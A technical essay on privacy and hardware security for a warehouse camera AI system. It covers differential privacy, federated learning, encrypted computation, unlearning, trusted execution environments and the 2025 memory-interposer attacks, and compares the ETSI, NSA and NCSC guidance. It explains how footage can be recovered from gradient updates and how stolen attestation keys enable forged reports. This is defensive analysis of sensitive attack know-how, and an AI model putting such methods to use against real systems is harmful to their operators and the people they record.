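*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can change what a computation reveals. Let *D* be a training set, and let *D′* be the same set without one record. Training has to involve some randomness, so each set could produce many different models. The training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection *O* of possible models,

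Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A small ε means that the record hardly affects which model comes out. The second number, δ, allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and developers normally make it tiny.

The usual way to achieve this changes each step of training.

1. The software picks a random sample of training examples.
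2. For each example, it calculates the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the error would change with each parameter.
3. It *clips* each gradient. If the gradient's length is more than a fixed limit *C*, the software shrinks it to *C*, so no example can have a larger effect than that.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and uses the result to adjust the parameters.

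More noise lowers ε, while more training steps raise it.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *O* be all the models that would make the attacker answer "yes, this record was in the training set". If the record was there, the chance of that answer is the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

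true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The definition also applies the other way round, to the models that make the attacker answer "no". This gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table uses the lower limit and treats δ as zero.

| ε | Most an attacker can find at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
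| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the first formula limits the true-positive rate only to 2,981%. A rate can't exceed 100% anyway, so the guarantee is practically worthless. At ε = 1 the guarantee is useful, because an attacker who starts out 10% sure that a record was in the training set can end up at most 23% sure.

The limit applies to any attacker, even one who already knows every other record. Real attackers usually do much worse than the limit allows, so a model with ε = 8 may resist every known attack even though its proven guarantee is too weak to be useful.

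Adding noise during training lowers accuracy considerably. A team at DeepMind reached 81.4% on the ten-category photographs in 2022 with ε = 8 and no outside data, against 93.6% for Jebreel and Sánchez's basic model. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* tuned the same kind of training to reach at least 88%, but an accuracy figure means little without its ε, because developers can always raise accuracy by adding less noise. Jebreel and Sánchez regard only ε of 1 or less as meaningful.

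### Why protecting a frame doesn't protect a driver

The guarantee covers one record, and a record is often one frame. Suppose a dock worker appears in 2,000 of the 10,000 training frames. Each frame removed multiplies the limit by e^ε, so ε for the worker as a whole is up to 2,000 times as large. With ε = 1 for each frame, the worker has ε = 2,000, which is effectively no protection. To give the worker ε = 1 this way, the service would need ε = 0.0005 for each frame.

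It is better to treat everything from one person as a single record. *Kinematics-Induced Multimodal 3D Human Pose Estimation with Subject-Level Privacy* (Sivangi and Deligianni, 2026) does this for a model that estimates body positions from a camera, a lidar and a radar. At each training step, the software selects some people at random, takes a few short recordings of each, and averages each person's gradients before clipping, so even a person with thousands of recordings has no more influence than *C*. To get a fair average from so few recordings, it spreads its choices over different actions and times and weights them by how common they are.

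This approach needs many people in each training step. Suppose *C* = 1, the noise also has size 1 for each parameter, and the model has a million parameters. Averaging over 20 people reduces the noise to 1/20 = 0.05 per parameter. Across all the parameters, the noise vector then has a length of about 0.05 × √1,000,000 = 50, while the useful part of the update has a length of at most about 1. With 20,000 people per step, the length of the noise falls to 0.05. That is feasible for a company with millions of customers but not for a warehouse with 40 workers.

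Sivangi and Deligianni also warn that the noise harms rare categories most, such as unusual poses. The alarm is meant to detect some of these poses, such as a burglar crouching behind a pallet.

At the dock, the service would also have to know which frames show the same driver, and recognising every driver in order to protect their privacy seems self-defeating. It could instead treat each day as one record, but this would protect a driver who came every day much less than someone who came once.

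### What federated learning hides

Booth and colleagues present federated learning as a way to train accurate models on large, varied datasets while protecting individuals' privacy. One round works as follows.

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own footage for a while.
3. Each site sends back its changes to the parameters, called an update.
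4. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and the next round starts from the result.

The footage stays where it is, but a picture can be recovered from an update. A unit in the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds the products and then adds a constant *b*. If *g* measures how strongly the error depends on the unit's total, the gradient for each weight is *g* × *xᵢ*, and the gradient for the constant is *g*. Dividing a weight's gradient by the constant's gradient therefore gives the pixel. For example, if the gradient is 0.2 for the constant and 0.10, 0.16 and 0.02 for three weights, the pixels were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

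If the site used several pictures at once, the division gives only a mixture of them. An attacker can instead start with random pictures, calculate the gradient they would produce, and adjust them until it matches the real gradient. This gets harder the more pictures the site uses and the more training steps it takes before replying. A dishonest coordinator can make recovering the pictures easier by sending a model whose units each respond to very few pictures.

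*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports a related attack on federated systems that recognise people's activities from wearable sensors. A curious server could match a sample of movement data to the participant who produced it with up to 92% accuracy, because people move differently. This figure is again an average, so it may overstate how reliably the server could identify any one person.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues classify updates as model parameters. This is technically correct, but an operator who relied on that classification might protect updates only as the developer's property and overlook that they can also reveal the operator's footage.

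*Secure aggregation* hides each site's update from the coordinator. Every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three warehouses want to send 5, 3 and 10. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share −15, and the second and third share 22.

| Warehouse | Real update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 + 40 − 15 = 30 |
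| Second | 3 | 3 − 40 + 22 = −15 |
| Third | 10 | 10 + 15 − 22 = 3 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the coordinator learns only the total. Practical versions need a way to recover when a site drops out halfway, because its numbers would no longer cancel. The total can still leak information about individual sites. If the coordinator secretly controls two of the three warehouses, it can subtract their updates from the total and read the third. Every site receives the shared model and can try membership inference on it. A coordinator who sees only totals can't use the median or a size limit to reject poisoned updates, unless the sites prove that their hidden updates are within the limit.

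So the claim by Booth and colleagues holds for raw footage but not for the information in it. They partly allow for this by recommending that both ends run inside trusted execution environments, areas of a processor shielded from the rest of the machine. The NSA also recommends combining the sites' results through *secure multi-party computation*, the family of methods that includes secure aggregation. The warehouses would still need differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals, and the noise would harm the model less with data on people from 20 sites than from one.

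### Computing on encrypted pictures

With *homomorphic encryption*, the cloud service could run a model on the dock's footage without being able to see it. The warehouse encrypts a picture, the service calculates with the encrypted numbers, and the warehouse decrypts the answer. The method is no longer quite as limited to simple models as Booth and colleagues described. In 2021, researchers ran a 20-layer image classifier on encrypted photographs in about three hours per picture, and later versions on graphics processors needed only seconds.

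But those photographs measured 32 by 32 pixels. A 1280 by 720 frame from the dock's cameras has 900 times as many pixels, and two cameras produce 60 frames a second. Even at one second per small picture, the service would be far too slow for a live alarm.

This is difficult because the usual schemes can only add and multiply, so developers have to replace simple steps such as "if negative, use zero" with approximations that use many multiplications. Each multiplication also increases a small error in the encrypted number, and the software regularly has to run a computationally demanding procedure to reduce it. Training needs far more arithmetic than running a model, so encrypted training is further from practical use. NSA also warns that computing demands may limit privacy-preserving techniques in general.

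Homomorphic encryption might suit an occasional check, such as comparing one face template with a list. It wouldn't stop the finished model from leaking its training data to anyone who can query it.

### Blurred faces and invented people

Blurring faces before upload takes little effort and makes a stolen training set less harmful, but it doesn't make the people anonymous. Anyone with the delivery schedule can still look up a blurred driver's name from the lorry, company jacket and arrival time. Jebreel and colleagues call such details *quasi-identifiers*, because none identifies a person alone but a combination may.

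A person's body can also identify them. Models that match pedestrians between pictures use each person's whole appearance, and Sivangi and Deligianni point out that someone can link body-pose data to individuals even when it comes from lidar or radar. Replacing the dock's cameras with a sensor that records no faces would therefore protect people's identities less than it seems. Sivangi and Deligianni also describe much of the anonymisation in computer vision as improvised and without formal guarantees.

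Blurring may not prevent identification. An attacker with photographs of all 40 workers could blur each one in the same way and look for the closest match, whereas a solid black box leaves no facial detail to compare. Either method changes the training data, so the developer should test the finished detector on people with uncovered faces. If a label such as "wearing safety glasses" depends on the face, somebody has to add it before the face is hidden, and will therefore see the original image.

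*Synthetic data* replaces real pictures with artificial ones. A developer can build a computer model of the dock and place invented people in it. The resulting pictures reveal nothing about real drivers but may not look enough like the real dock. The developer can instead train an image generator on the footage. Its pictures look more realistic, but generators sometimes reproduce training pictures almost exactly, especially ones that appear many times. Camera footage is full of near-duplicates, since a driver who stands still for ten seconds appears in 300 almost identical frames. The developer should remove near-duplicates before training and compare each generated picture with its nearest real one. If the generator was trained with differential privacy, its pictures have the same guarantee, because later processing can't weaken it, but the same noise also lowers their quality.

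### Deleting a driver from a model

Suppose a driver asks the warehouse to erase all pictures of them, a right that the GDPR gives people in many circumstances. The cloud service deletes the driver's 20 training frames, but the model doesn't change, because the training software has already used those frames to calculate its parameters. The previous model, which the service keeps in case the new one fails, also reflects them.

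The only simple and certain remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the frames. The dock's monthly retraining could do this at no extra cost, but only if it doesn't start from last month's parameters. If it does, traces of the driver may fade without ever disappearing completely.

*Machine unlearning* covers ways to remove a record's influence with less computation. One way is to divide the data among many models, as Deep Partition Aggregation does against poisoning, and retrain only the models that used the deleted record. If a driver's 20 frames were scattered at random among 50 models, the service would have to retrain about 17 of them. Grouping the frames by day, as Temporal Aggregation does, would reduce this to one model for a driver who visited once, but wouldn't help with a driver who visited daily.

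Other methods adjust the existing parameters, for example by training the model to do worse on the deleted frames. These methods are fast, but they usually lack proof that the resulting model matches one that never used the frames. They can also overshoot and make the model unusually bad on one driver's frames, which suggests that somebody deleted them.

Checking that a company has done any of this is difficult. Öztürk and Marcel suggest that individuals or regulators could use membership inference to find out whether a model still reflects someone's data. A positive result might be useful evidence, but a negative one is almost meaningless for a well-trained model. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests with transfer learning, the strongest attack found only 0.8% of the training pictures in the ten-category dataset at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A company that ignored an erasure request would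 pass such a test more than 99% of the time. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the training, the attack flagged quite different pictures at very low false-positive rates. Testing many pictures of the same person would be more informative, particularly for a face-recognition model with few people in its training set.

The parameters alone can't show which data a model was trained on, because different training sets can produce the same parameters. An auditor therefore has to check the training process, using signed lists of the frames in each version, the training software and its random choices. If the software always produces the same model from the same inputs, the auditor can repeat the training without the driver's data and compare the models' hashes. If a company can't show which data it used, a regulator or court may order it to delete the whole model.

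## Can hardware protection be relied on for devices in the field?

An auditor who repeats the training and compares hashes has to trust the computer that calculates them. Most other defences also depend on a trustworthy computer. The dock's server checks signatures, encrypts footage and keeps confidence scores private, but an intruder who replaces its operating system can disable all three protections. The IMSS framework therefore starts by securing the machine and adds four more layers of defence on top.

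### The five layers

| Layer, from the bottom up | What it covers | Example at the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Platform security | Hardware, firmware, operating system and device identity | The server starts only software that its makers have signed |
| Workload protection | Programs while they are running | Other software on the server cannot read the analytics program's memory |
| Intellectual-property protection | The developer's model and software | The developer encrypts the model and limits its use with a licence |
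| Data protection | Confidentiality, integrity and provenance of data | The cameras sign their footage |
| Trustworthiness | Fairness, robustness and explainable results | The developer tests whether the model misses people in dark coats |

Booth and colleagues hold that the upper layers fail without the lowest, because each runs on software that the layers below it load. An encrypted model, for example, needs a key. The program that uses the key runs under an operating system that could copy the key, and *firmware*, the software stored in the device's chips, loads that operating system. Anyone who alters the firmware can therefore get the key, however strong the encryption is.

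This is convincing for encryption and access control, but less so for the top layer, since a developer can test a model for fairness on any computer. A secure platform also doesn't guarantee that the upper layers work. A server with secure hardware will still run a poisoned model, and the hardware won't stop an attacker from logging in with a factory password, which is how the Mirai botnet took over cameras.

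### From the power switch to the running model

A *root of trust* is the component from which all other checks on a device start. An attacker must not be able to change it, so makers ideally build it into the hardware. Suppose the dock's server has one, and the developer wants the model to run only if the server is in a known state.

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program from read-only memory. This program and a hash of the maker's public key, which the factory burned into the chip, are the root of trust.
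2. The program checks the signature on the next piece of software and stops if it is invalid. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. This is *verified boot*, often called secure boot.
3. Before each piece runs, the previous one also hashes it and adds the hash to a register in a security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM). The new value is H(old value, H(next piece)). Software can add to this register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order. This is *measured boot*.
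4. The developer's licence server sends a fresh random number. The TPM signs the register's value together with that number, and the processor signs a similar report on the software in its trusted execution environment (TEE). This signed evidence is *attestation*. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old answer.
5. The licence server compares the evidence with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the model's key, encrypted so that only software inside that TEE can read it.
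6. The dock's server decrypts the model inside the TEE, where the operating system can't read it.

Verified boot stops the server from starting an operating system that an intruder has altered, because its signature is no longer valid. It doesn't stop an outdated operating system with a known flaw, which still has a valid signature. Measured boot gives a different register value for the outdated system, so the developer can withhold the key.

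*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's TEE, which shields a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. The paper points out that attestation shows which software the machine loaded, not whether that software is correct. If the dock's model has a backdoor, attestation will confirm that the server is running that model. The measurement also covers only the starting state, so it won't change if somebody later exploits a flaw in the program. A TEE can't keep the alarm working either, because whoever controls the server can still turn it off.

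### An encrypted, licensed model

Booth and colleagues' main example of model protection is the Security Add-on for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models efficiently on its hardware. The developer encrypts the model, protects it against changes and issues each customer a licence with terms of use. The add-on encrypts the model's key with the customer's public key and ties it to the security chip in the customer's machine. When the machine loads the model, the add-on checks the licence and decrypts the model in an isolated virtual machine. OpenVINO's listed requirements for the add-on include a TPM, secure boot and access to a certificate authority, so the add-on relies on the platform layer, as it should under the framework.

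However, Intel no longer maintains it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code as archived, with the last change in October 2024 and a notice that Intel has ceased development. One version of the OpenVINO manual still describes the add-on as the toolkit's main security measure, so a developer could easily adopt it without noticing that development has stopped. The code is open source, so somebody else could take it over, but until then a developer who used it at the dock would have to find and fix its flaws alone.

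Licensing also creates a new way for the alarm to fail. If the server restarts during an internet outage, it can't reach the licence service, and the warehouse may have no working model until the connection returns. The contract should allow a grace period.

### Signing the model instead

A signature is simpler because the server needs only the developer's public key to check it before loading the model. The server therefore holds no secret that a thief could use to sign another model. The signature should also cover the model's version number and settings such as the alarm threshold.

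| Attacker | Signed model | Encrypted model file | Encrypted model opened in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the server's disk | Can read the model | Cannot read it, unless the key is on the disk too | Cannot read it, unless the key is on the disk too |
| Intruder who swaps the model file | The check exposes the swap | Exposed only if the encryption also checks integrity | Exposed only if the encryption also checks integrity |
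| Intruder who controls the operating system | Can read the model and skip the check | Can read the model in memory | Should not be able to read it |
| Competitor who queries the model | Can train a copy | Can train a copy | Can train a copy |

The warehouse mainly needs to protect the model's integrity, because an attacker could replace the model with one that fails to detect burglars. Signing and verified boot provide that protection at little cost. Keeping the model secret matters mostly to the developer, who should probably pay for the encryption and the trusted execution environment (TEE).

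### The attacks of 2025

A server's memory modules are separate from its processor, so an attacker could tap the connection between them. Processors with a TEE therefore encrypt the data they store in memory. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection, all using an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which SecurityWeek covers in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of that team then attacked newer memory. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

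| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access to the server | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| TEEs affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| What it exposed | Protected memory, which the attacker could read and, on SGX, also change | The key that signs attestations | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

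SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX key within 45 minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, includes a description of TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes. Someone who owns the machine can meet the requirement to control the operating system without much difficulty, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to withstand a hostile operating system.

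Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for tapping a server's wires at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. The warehouse should therefore lower its estimate of what it costs to tap its own server.

The underlying weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always gives the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values without the key. Intel's older design for PCs avoided this but protected only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server versions cover up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption with a *microcode* update, a change to the processor's internal instructions. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

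### Forged attestations

The stolen attestation keys are more worrying than the exposed memory because they can let an attacker obtain the model's key without going near the dock. The attacker can buy a similar server, extract its attestation key and sign a false report that the model is about to run in a genuine TEE. If the licence server checks nothing else, it will send the model's key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues did much the same with real applications, which passed attestation while running without any TEE protection. Their Intel keys came from machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date.

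The developer can defend against this by checking which machine sent the request. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that guards a server signs a certificate for the unique number of that server's processor. The licence server checks that the number in the attestation matches the certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its processors. A forged report from the attacker's server would fail because its key belongs to a different processor.

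This works only if the organisation keeps attackers away from the machine. It doesn't help if the customer is the attacker, for example when a competitor of the developer buys the whole system.

Restricting physical access is not always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker with such a secret can forge attestation reports for those processors.

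### What the chip makers promised

Responding to the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks, Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was never meant to stop such physical attacks, citing a paper it had published in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, but noted that an integrity setting on newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

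An earlier attack, BadRAM, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory for signs of BadRAM at start-up, but Battering RAM evades this check.

The makers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it creates a problem for the IMSS framework. Booth and colleagues write that edge devices can't rely on a guarded building and need physical defences of their own. They recommend Intel's TEEs for such devices, even though Intel does not claim that they protect against attackers who can open the machine. The advice to start with hardware still holds for attacks over a network, but the book overstates how well the hardware protects devices that strangers can reach.

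### A camera on a pole and a server in a locked room

All three attacks targeted server processors, so they don't show that a camera's chip has the same flaw. But many small chips keep protected and ordinary memory apart without encrypting either, so a thief might not need such an elaborate attack.

Arm's *Platform Threat Model and Security Goals* (2020) is closer to what a camera on a pole needs. It expects every device to resist thieves, dishonest repairers and attackers with soldering irons. Its list of threats includes tapping the memory connection. It expects only devices that need extra protection to resist harder attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to cause errors. The document is an early draft that sets goals, so it doesn't show that any particular camera meets them.

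A thief can take a camera home and work on it for months. The warehouse operator should therefore assume that a determined thief will eventually extract everything in it, and should limit how useful the contents would be to the thief. If 500 cameras share one key, a single theft exposes them all, so each camera should have its own. The operator can then cancel a stolen camera's key and distrust anything signed with it after the camera went offline. The camera should store little footage and have no key to the archive. It would also be better to run the developer's most valuable model on the server.

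The locked room gives the server much better protection. To insert an interposer, an attacker would have to enter the room, open the case and normally switch the server off, and the missing status messages would alert the guard. The TEE can then protect the model and data from a remote intruder who controls the operating system, as its makers intended, so it is worth having if the server's processor includes one. The lock also has to keep out maintenance staff who don't need access to the server, since KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

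The TEE may not protect the developer's model from the warehouse, because the warehouse has physical access to the device. At 20 seconds a picture and $15 an hour, labelling 100,000 pictures of cars would cost about $8,300. Equipment to attack the TEE is much cheaper, at less than $1,000, though the attacker also needs skill. A licence contract and regular improvements to the model probably protect the developer's income better than the TEE does.

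### What a small device can afford

The dock's microphone might contain only a *microcontroller*, a small processor with little memory that cannot run encrypted virtual machines. It can still have a root of trust, signed firmware and an isolated area for sensitive code. Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security software for such chips, includes an example speech detector that runs in its own isolated partition and receives the sound there. Ordinary programs on the chip can only request the result.

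The example's threat model lists four threats and scores their severity from 0 to 10.

| Threat | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious program times how long the detector is busy and works out whether anybody spoke | 2.9 | None yet; the detector could answer without making other programs wait |
| A malicious program calls the detector constantly, so others can't use it | 6.2 | Left to the ordinary operating system |
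| Constant interrupts make the detector miss sound and perhaps give a wrong answer | 5.1 | Outside the project's scope |
| Manipulated sensor data makes the detector fail or reveals data in its partition | 6.8 | Isolation should keep the damage inside the partition |

Isolation does not fully prevent any of these threats, but it limits the damage, so a flaw in the speech detector shouldn't expose the device's keys in another partition. The sensor data has the highest score. The threat model treats this data as untrusted even though the hardware that delivers it is on the protected side, and hardware security cannot be used to distinguish a real voice from one played through a loudspeaker.

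The timing threat is also worth fixing at the dock, despite its low score, because a burglar who knows when people are talking could work out when the building is empty.

### Keeping devices secure for ten years

A camera may stay on its pole for ten years, so its maker has to be able to fix its software remotely. Requiring a valid signature keeps out forged updates, but an attacker could still install an old signed version with a known flaw. To prevent this *rollback*, the device keeps a counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 7, the device refuses version 6. The device should raise the counter only after the new version has run properly. Otherwise, a faulty update could leave it with no version it can start.

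Updates also complicate attestation, because new software changes the measurements. If the warehouse updates its server on Friday and the developer doesn't add the new values until Monday, the licence server could withhold the model's key all weekend. The developer should approve the new values before the warehouse installs the update.

Keys need replacing too, because a thief who steals the maker's signing key could send malicious firmware to every camera of that model. The factory should put the hashes of at least two public keys in each chip, with a way to disable one permanently. The maker should store the spare private key offline.

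### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Signature methods can also become unsafe. A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that keep the common ones, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, secure. *Post-quantum* methods use other problems that such a computer should not be able to solve.

AI has added another reason to hurry. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch that keeps the same method won't remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the two companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so the warehouse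 can't tell whether its cameras use one of them.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of US national security systems to speed up the same change (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The appeal doesn't bind warehouse operators. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the NSA's top priorities. Ishikiriyama writes for wolfSSL, which sells software for this purpose, but the priority makes sense because these parts are the hardest to change later.

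A root of trust is trustworthy because nobody can alter it, but this also means nobody can add a new signature method to it. If a camera's read-only program checks only elliptic-curve signatures, the maker can add a post-quantum check to the software that loads next, but an attacker who can forge elliptic-curve signatures can replace that software, including the new check. AMD's TEE has a related problem because it signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve method.

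The size of the new signatures is a smaller obstacle. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the middle version of NIST's ML-DSA standard takes 3,309. The difference adds little to a firmware update of several megabytes. A camera that signs its video every two seconds would send about 1.6 kilobytes more per second, less than 0.3% of the video at Booth and colleagues' data rates. The larger signatures may be harder to fit on a microcontroller with little memory.

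A new method can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, although no system in use was affected. A buyer should therefore look for a chip that can require two different kinds of signature, so an attacker has to forge both. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security depends only on the strength of a hash function.

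Cameras that are already installed can't be given a new root of trust. The warehouse can put them on a separate network that only the dock's server can reach, and have the server check a post-quantum signature on every update before passing it on. This keeps a forged update from reaching every camera over the internet, but it doesn't stop someone who can physically reach a camera.

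## What must be protected at each stage of the system's life, and what does the law require?

A camera that stays on its pole for ten years will outlast about 120 monthly versions of the dock's model. Each version goes through much the same stages, but the data present and the people who can damage it differ at each stage.

| Stage | Data present | Who can read or write it | Control that comes first |
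|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None, apart from sample footage | The designers | Deciding what not to record |
| Data collection | Inputs, stored outputs, new training data | Sensors write, passers-by contribute, labellers read frames and write labels | A signature at the camera and a record of each source |
| Training | Training data, trial inferences on test footage | The training software reads the data and writes the model | Read-only access to a signed version of the data |
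| Distribution | Only the traces of training data that the model has memorised | The developer writes the model, the dock's server reads it | A signature on the model |
| Operation | Inputs, outputs, inferences | Sensors write inputs, the server writes the rest, staff read what their role allows | Access control |
| Retraining | All four categories | Everyone from the collection and training stages, plus guards whose marks become labels | Checks on new footage before it joins the training set |
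| Retirement | Old outputs, inferences, training data and backups | Anyone who gets hold of the discarded hardware | Erasing the keys and the drives |

Designers handle almost no data, but their decisions determine what can leak years later. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, tells developers to manage the risk of unneeded functions. Its example is a model that accepts several kinds of data in a system that uses only one. If the dock's alarm never needs speech, the microphone could send a sound level instead of a recording. The model's size also matters. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that a model with too much capacity for its dataset is more likely to memorise its training examples.

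### Does training data disappear after deployment?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list the dataset as "Not Present" in a deployed system and the model's parameters as "Read Only". Both entries are right for a camera that runs a finished model and sends nothing back. The dataset entry is already doubtful at the dock, where the server's archive contains the originals of the frames that the cloud service trains on.

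For a device that retrains in the field, both entries are wrong. In federated learning, each site keeps its own training footage and labels, and its training software has to write new parameters. An intruder who takes over one device can therefore read the training data, poison it and change the model without attacking the developer. In their list of deployment-stage assets, the researchers are more careful than in their summary and count training data as present "implicitly, through model".

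They also suggest using separate paths to collect retraining data and deliver live results. At the dock, tampering with the copy meant for the cloud would then leave tonight's alarm unaffected, but it could still affect next month's alarm through the new model. The separate copy also gives attackers more data to steal.

ETSI's standard is also hard to apply to field retraining. Provision 5.2.2-3 restricts training data that isn't based on public sources to training and development environments. ETSI defines training data as data used to train a model, so under a literal reading the warehouse would break the rule by keeping the original of any frame that the cloud service had used. ETSI can't have intended that. A more sensible reading is that a device may train locally if it keeps the training data in a separate area with its own access rules, but ETSI doesn't say whether part of a camera's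 memory would count as a "dedicated environment".

NCSC's advice is nearly the opposite. It suggests local training as an option when the developer doesn't need to update a central model, but warns that each device may then behave slightly differently. If 20 warehouses each retrained their own model every month, they would produce 240 different models a year. The developer couldn't publish one hash for all of them, and would learn little about the other 19 sites from a test at one.

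### What ETSI asks for

ETSI's standard groups 13 principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It assigns most duties to *developers*, *system operators* and *data custodians*, who control access to data and its integrity. The warehouse is both an operator and a custodian. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. These are the provisions that matter most for data.

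| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Developers | Keep an audit trail that covers datasets and models | Shall |
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, operators, custodians | Keep an inventory of assets and how they depend on each other | Shall |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Operators | Make sure they can restore a known good state | Should |
| 5.2.1-4 | All three, and end-users | Protect training and test data from unauthorised access | Shall |
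| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, operators, custodians | Check and clean data, and repeat this when feedback or continual learning changes the model | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers, operators | Repeat the evaluation of any released model they intend to use | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Document the sources of training data and how long they keep it | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers | Release hashes of model components | Shall |
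| 5.2.4-2 | Developers | Document where public training data came from, and how they obtained and used it | Shall |
| 5.3.1-1 | Operators | Tell end-users where and how the system uses and stores their data | Shall |
| 5.5.1-2 | Developers, operators | Involve custodians and securely delete "applicable data" when decommissioning | Shall |

An inventory with dependencies is a good place to start because it would show the warehouse that its March footage helped to produce the April model. ETSI's rules on sources are less helpful for the dock. Its detailed requirements cover public data, which anyone could have poisoned, and it recommends recording the web address and time of each download. For private footage, ETSI only recommends naming the source, even though a passer-by with an umbrella can influence that footage too. ETSI requires hashes for model components but not for datasets.

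Parts of the ETSI text need repair. Provision 5.2.1-4 refers readers to principle 7, on the supply chain, for details on securing data, but that principle covers software, models and components and has no specific rule for data. ETSI also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by an AI system. A driver whose face the dock's camera records is directly affected, and so seems to fall outside the definition. Drivers aren't end-users either, because they don't use the system, so provision 5.3.1-1 doesn't require anyone to tell them about the retraining.

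### Where the guidance differs

NSA and its partner agencies wrote their AI data security sheet mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its ten practices are to use reliable sources and track provenance, verify integrity, sign revisions, use trusted infrastructure, classify data, encrypt it, store it securely, apply privacy-preserving techniques, delete data securely and keep reassessing the risks. The sheet then details the risks from the data supply chain, poisoned data and drift.

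The NSA advises buyers of data to consider demanding a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign one, so the warehouse should also ask which checks the supplier ran and what the results were.

An abrupt change in the data can have a harmless cause, although NSA's rule of thumb is that it suggests an attack. The first cause of drift that NSA lists is a change in how data reaches the model, such as a switch from miles to kilometres. If somebody reset the dock's thermal sensor from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the reading for a body at 37 degrees would jump to 98.6. Operators should therefore check whether any settings have changed recently before they look for an intruder.

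NCSC's principles date from August 2022 and, according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2024), were updated on 22 May 2024. Although NCSC says they are not a checklist, its advice on records is the most practical of the three. NCSC wants each dataset and model to have a named owner, and suggests recording how the data was collected, how sensitive it is, how long to keep it and how to destroy it. It also treats models and datasets separately, because one dataset can feed several models. If the service trains models for both the dock and the head office on the same footage, the footage will still influence one model after the other is deleted.

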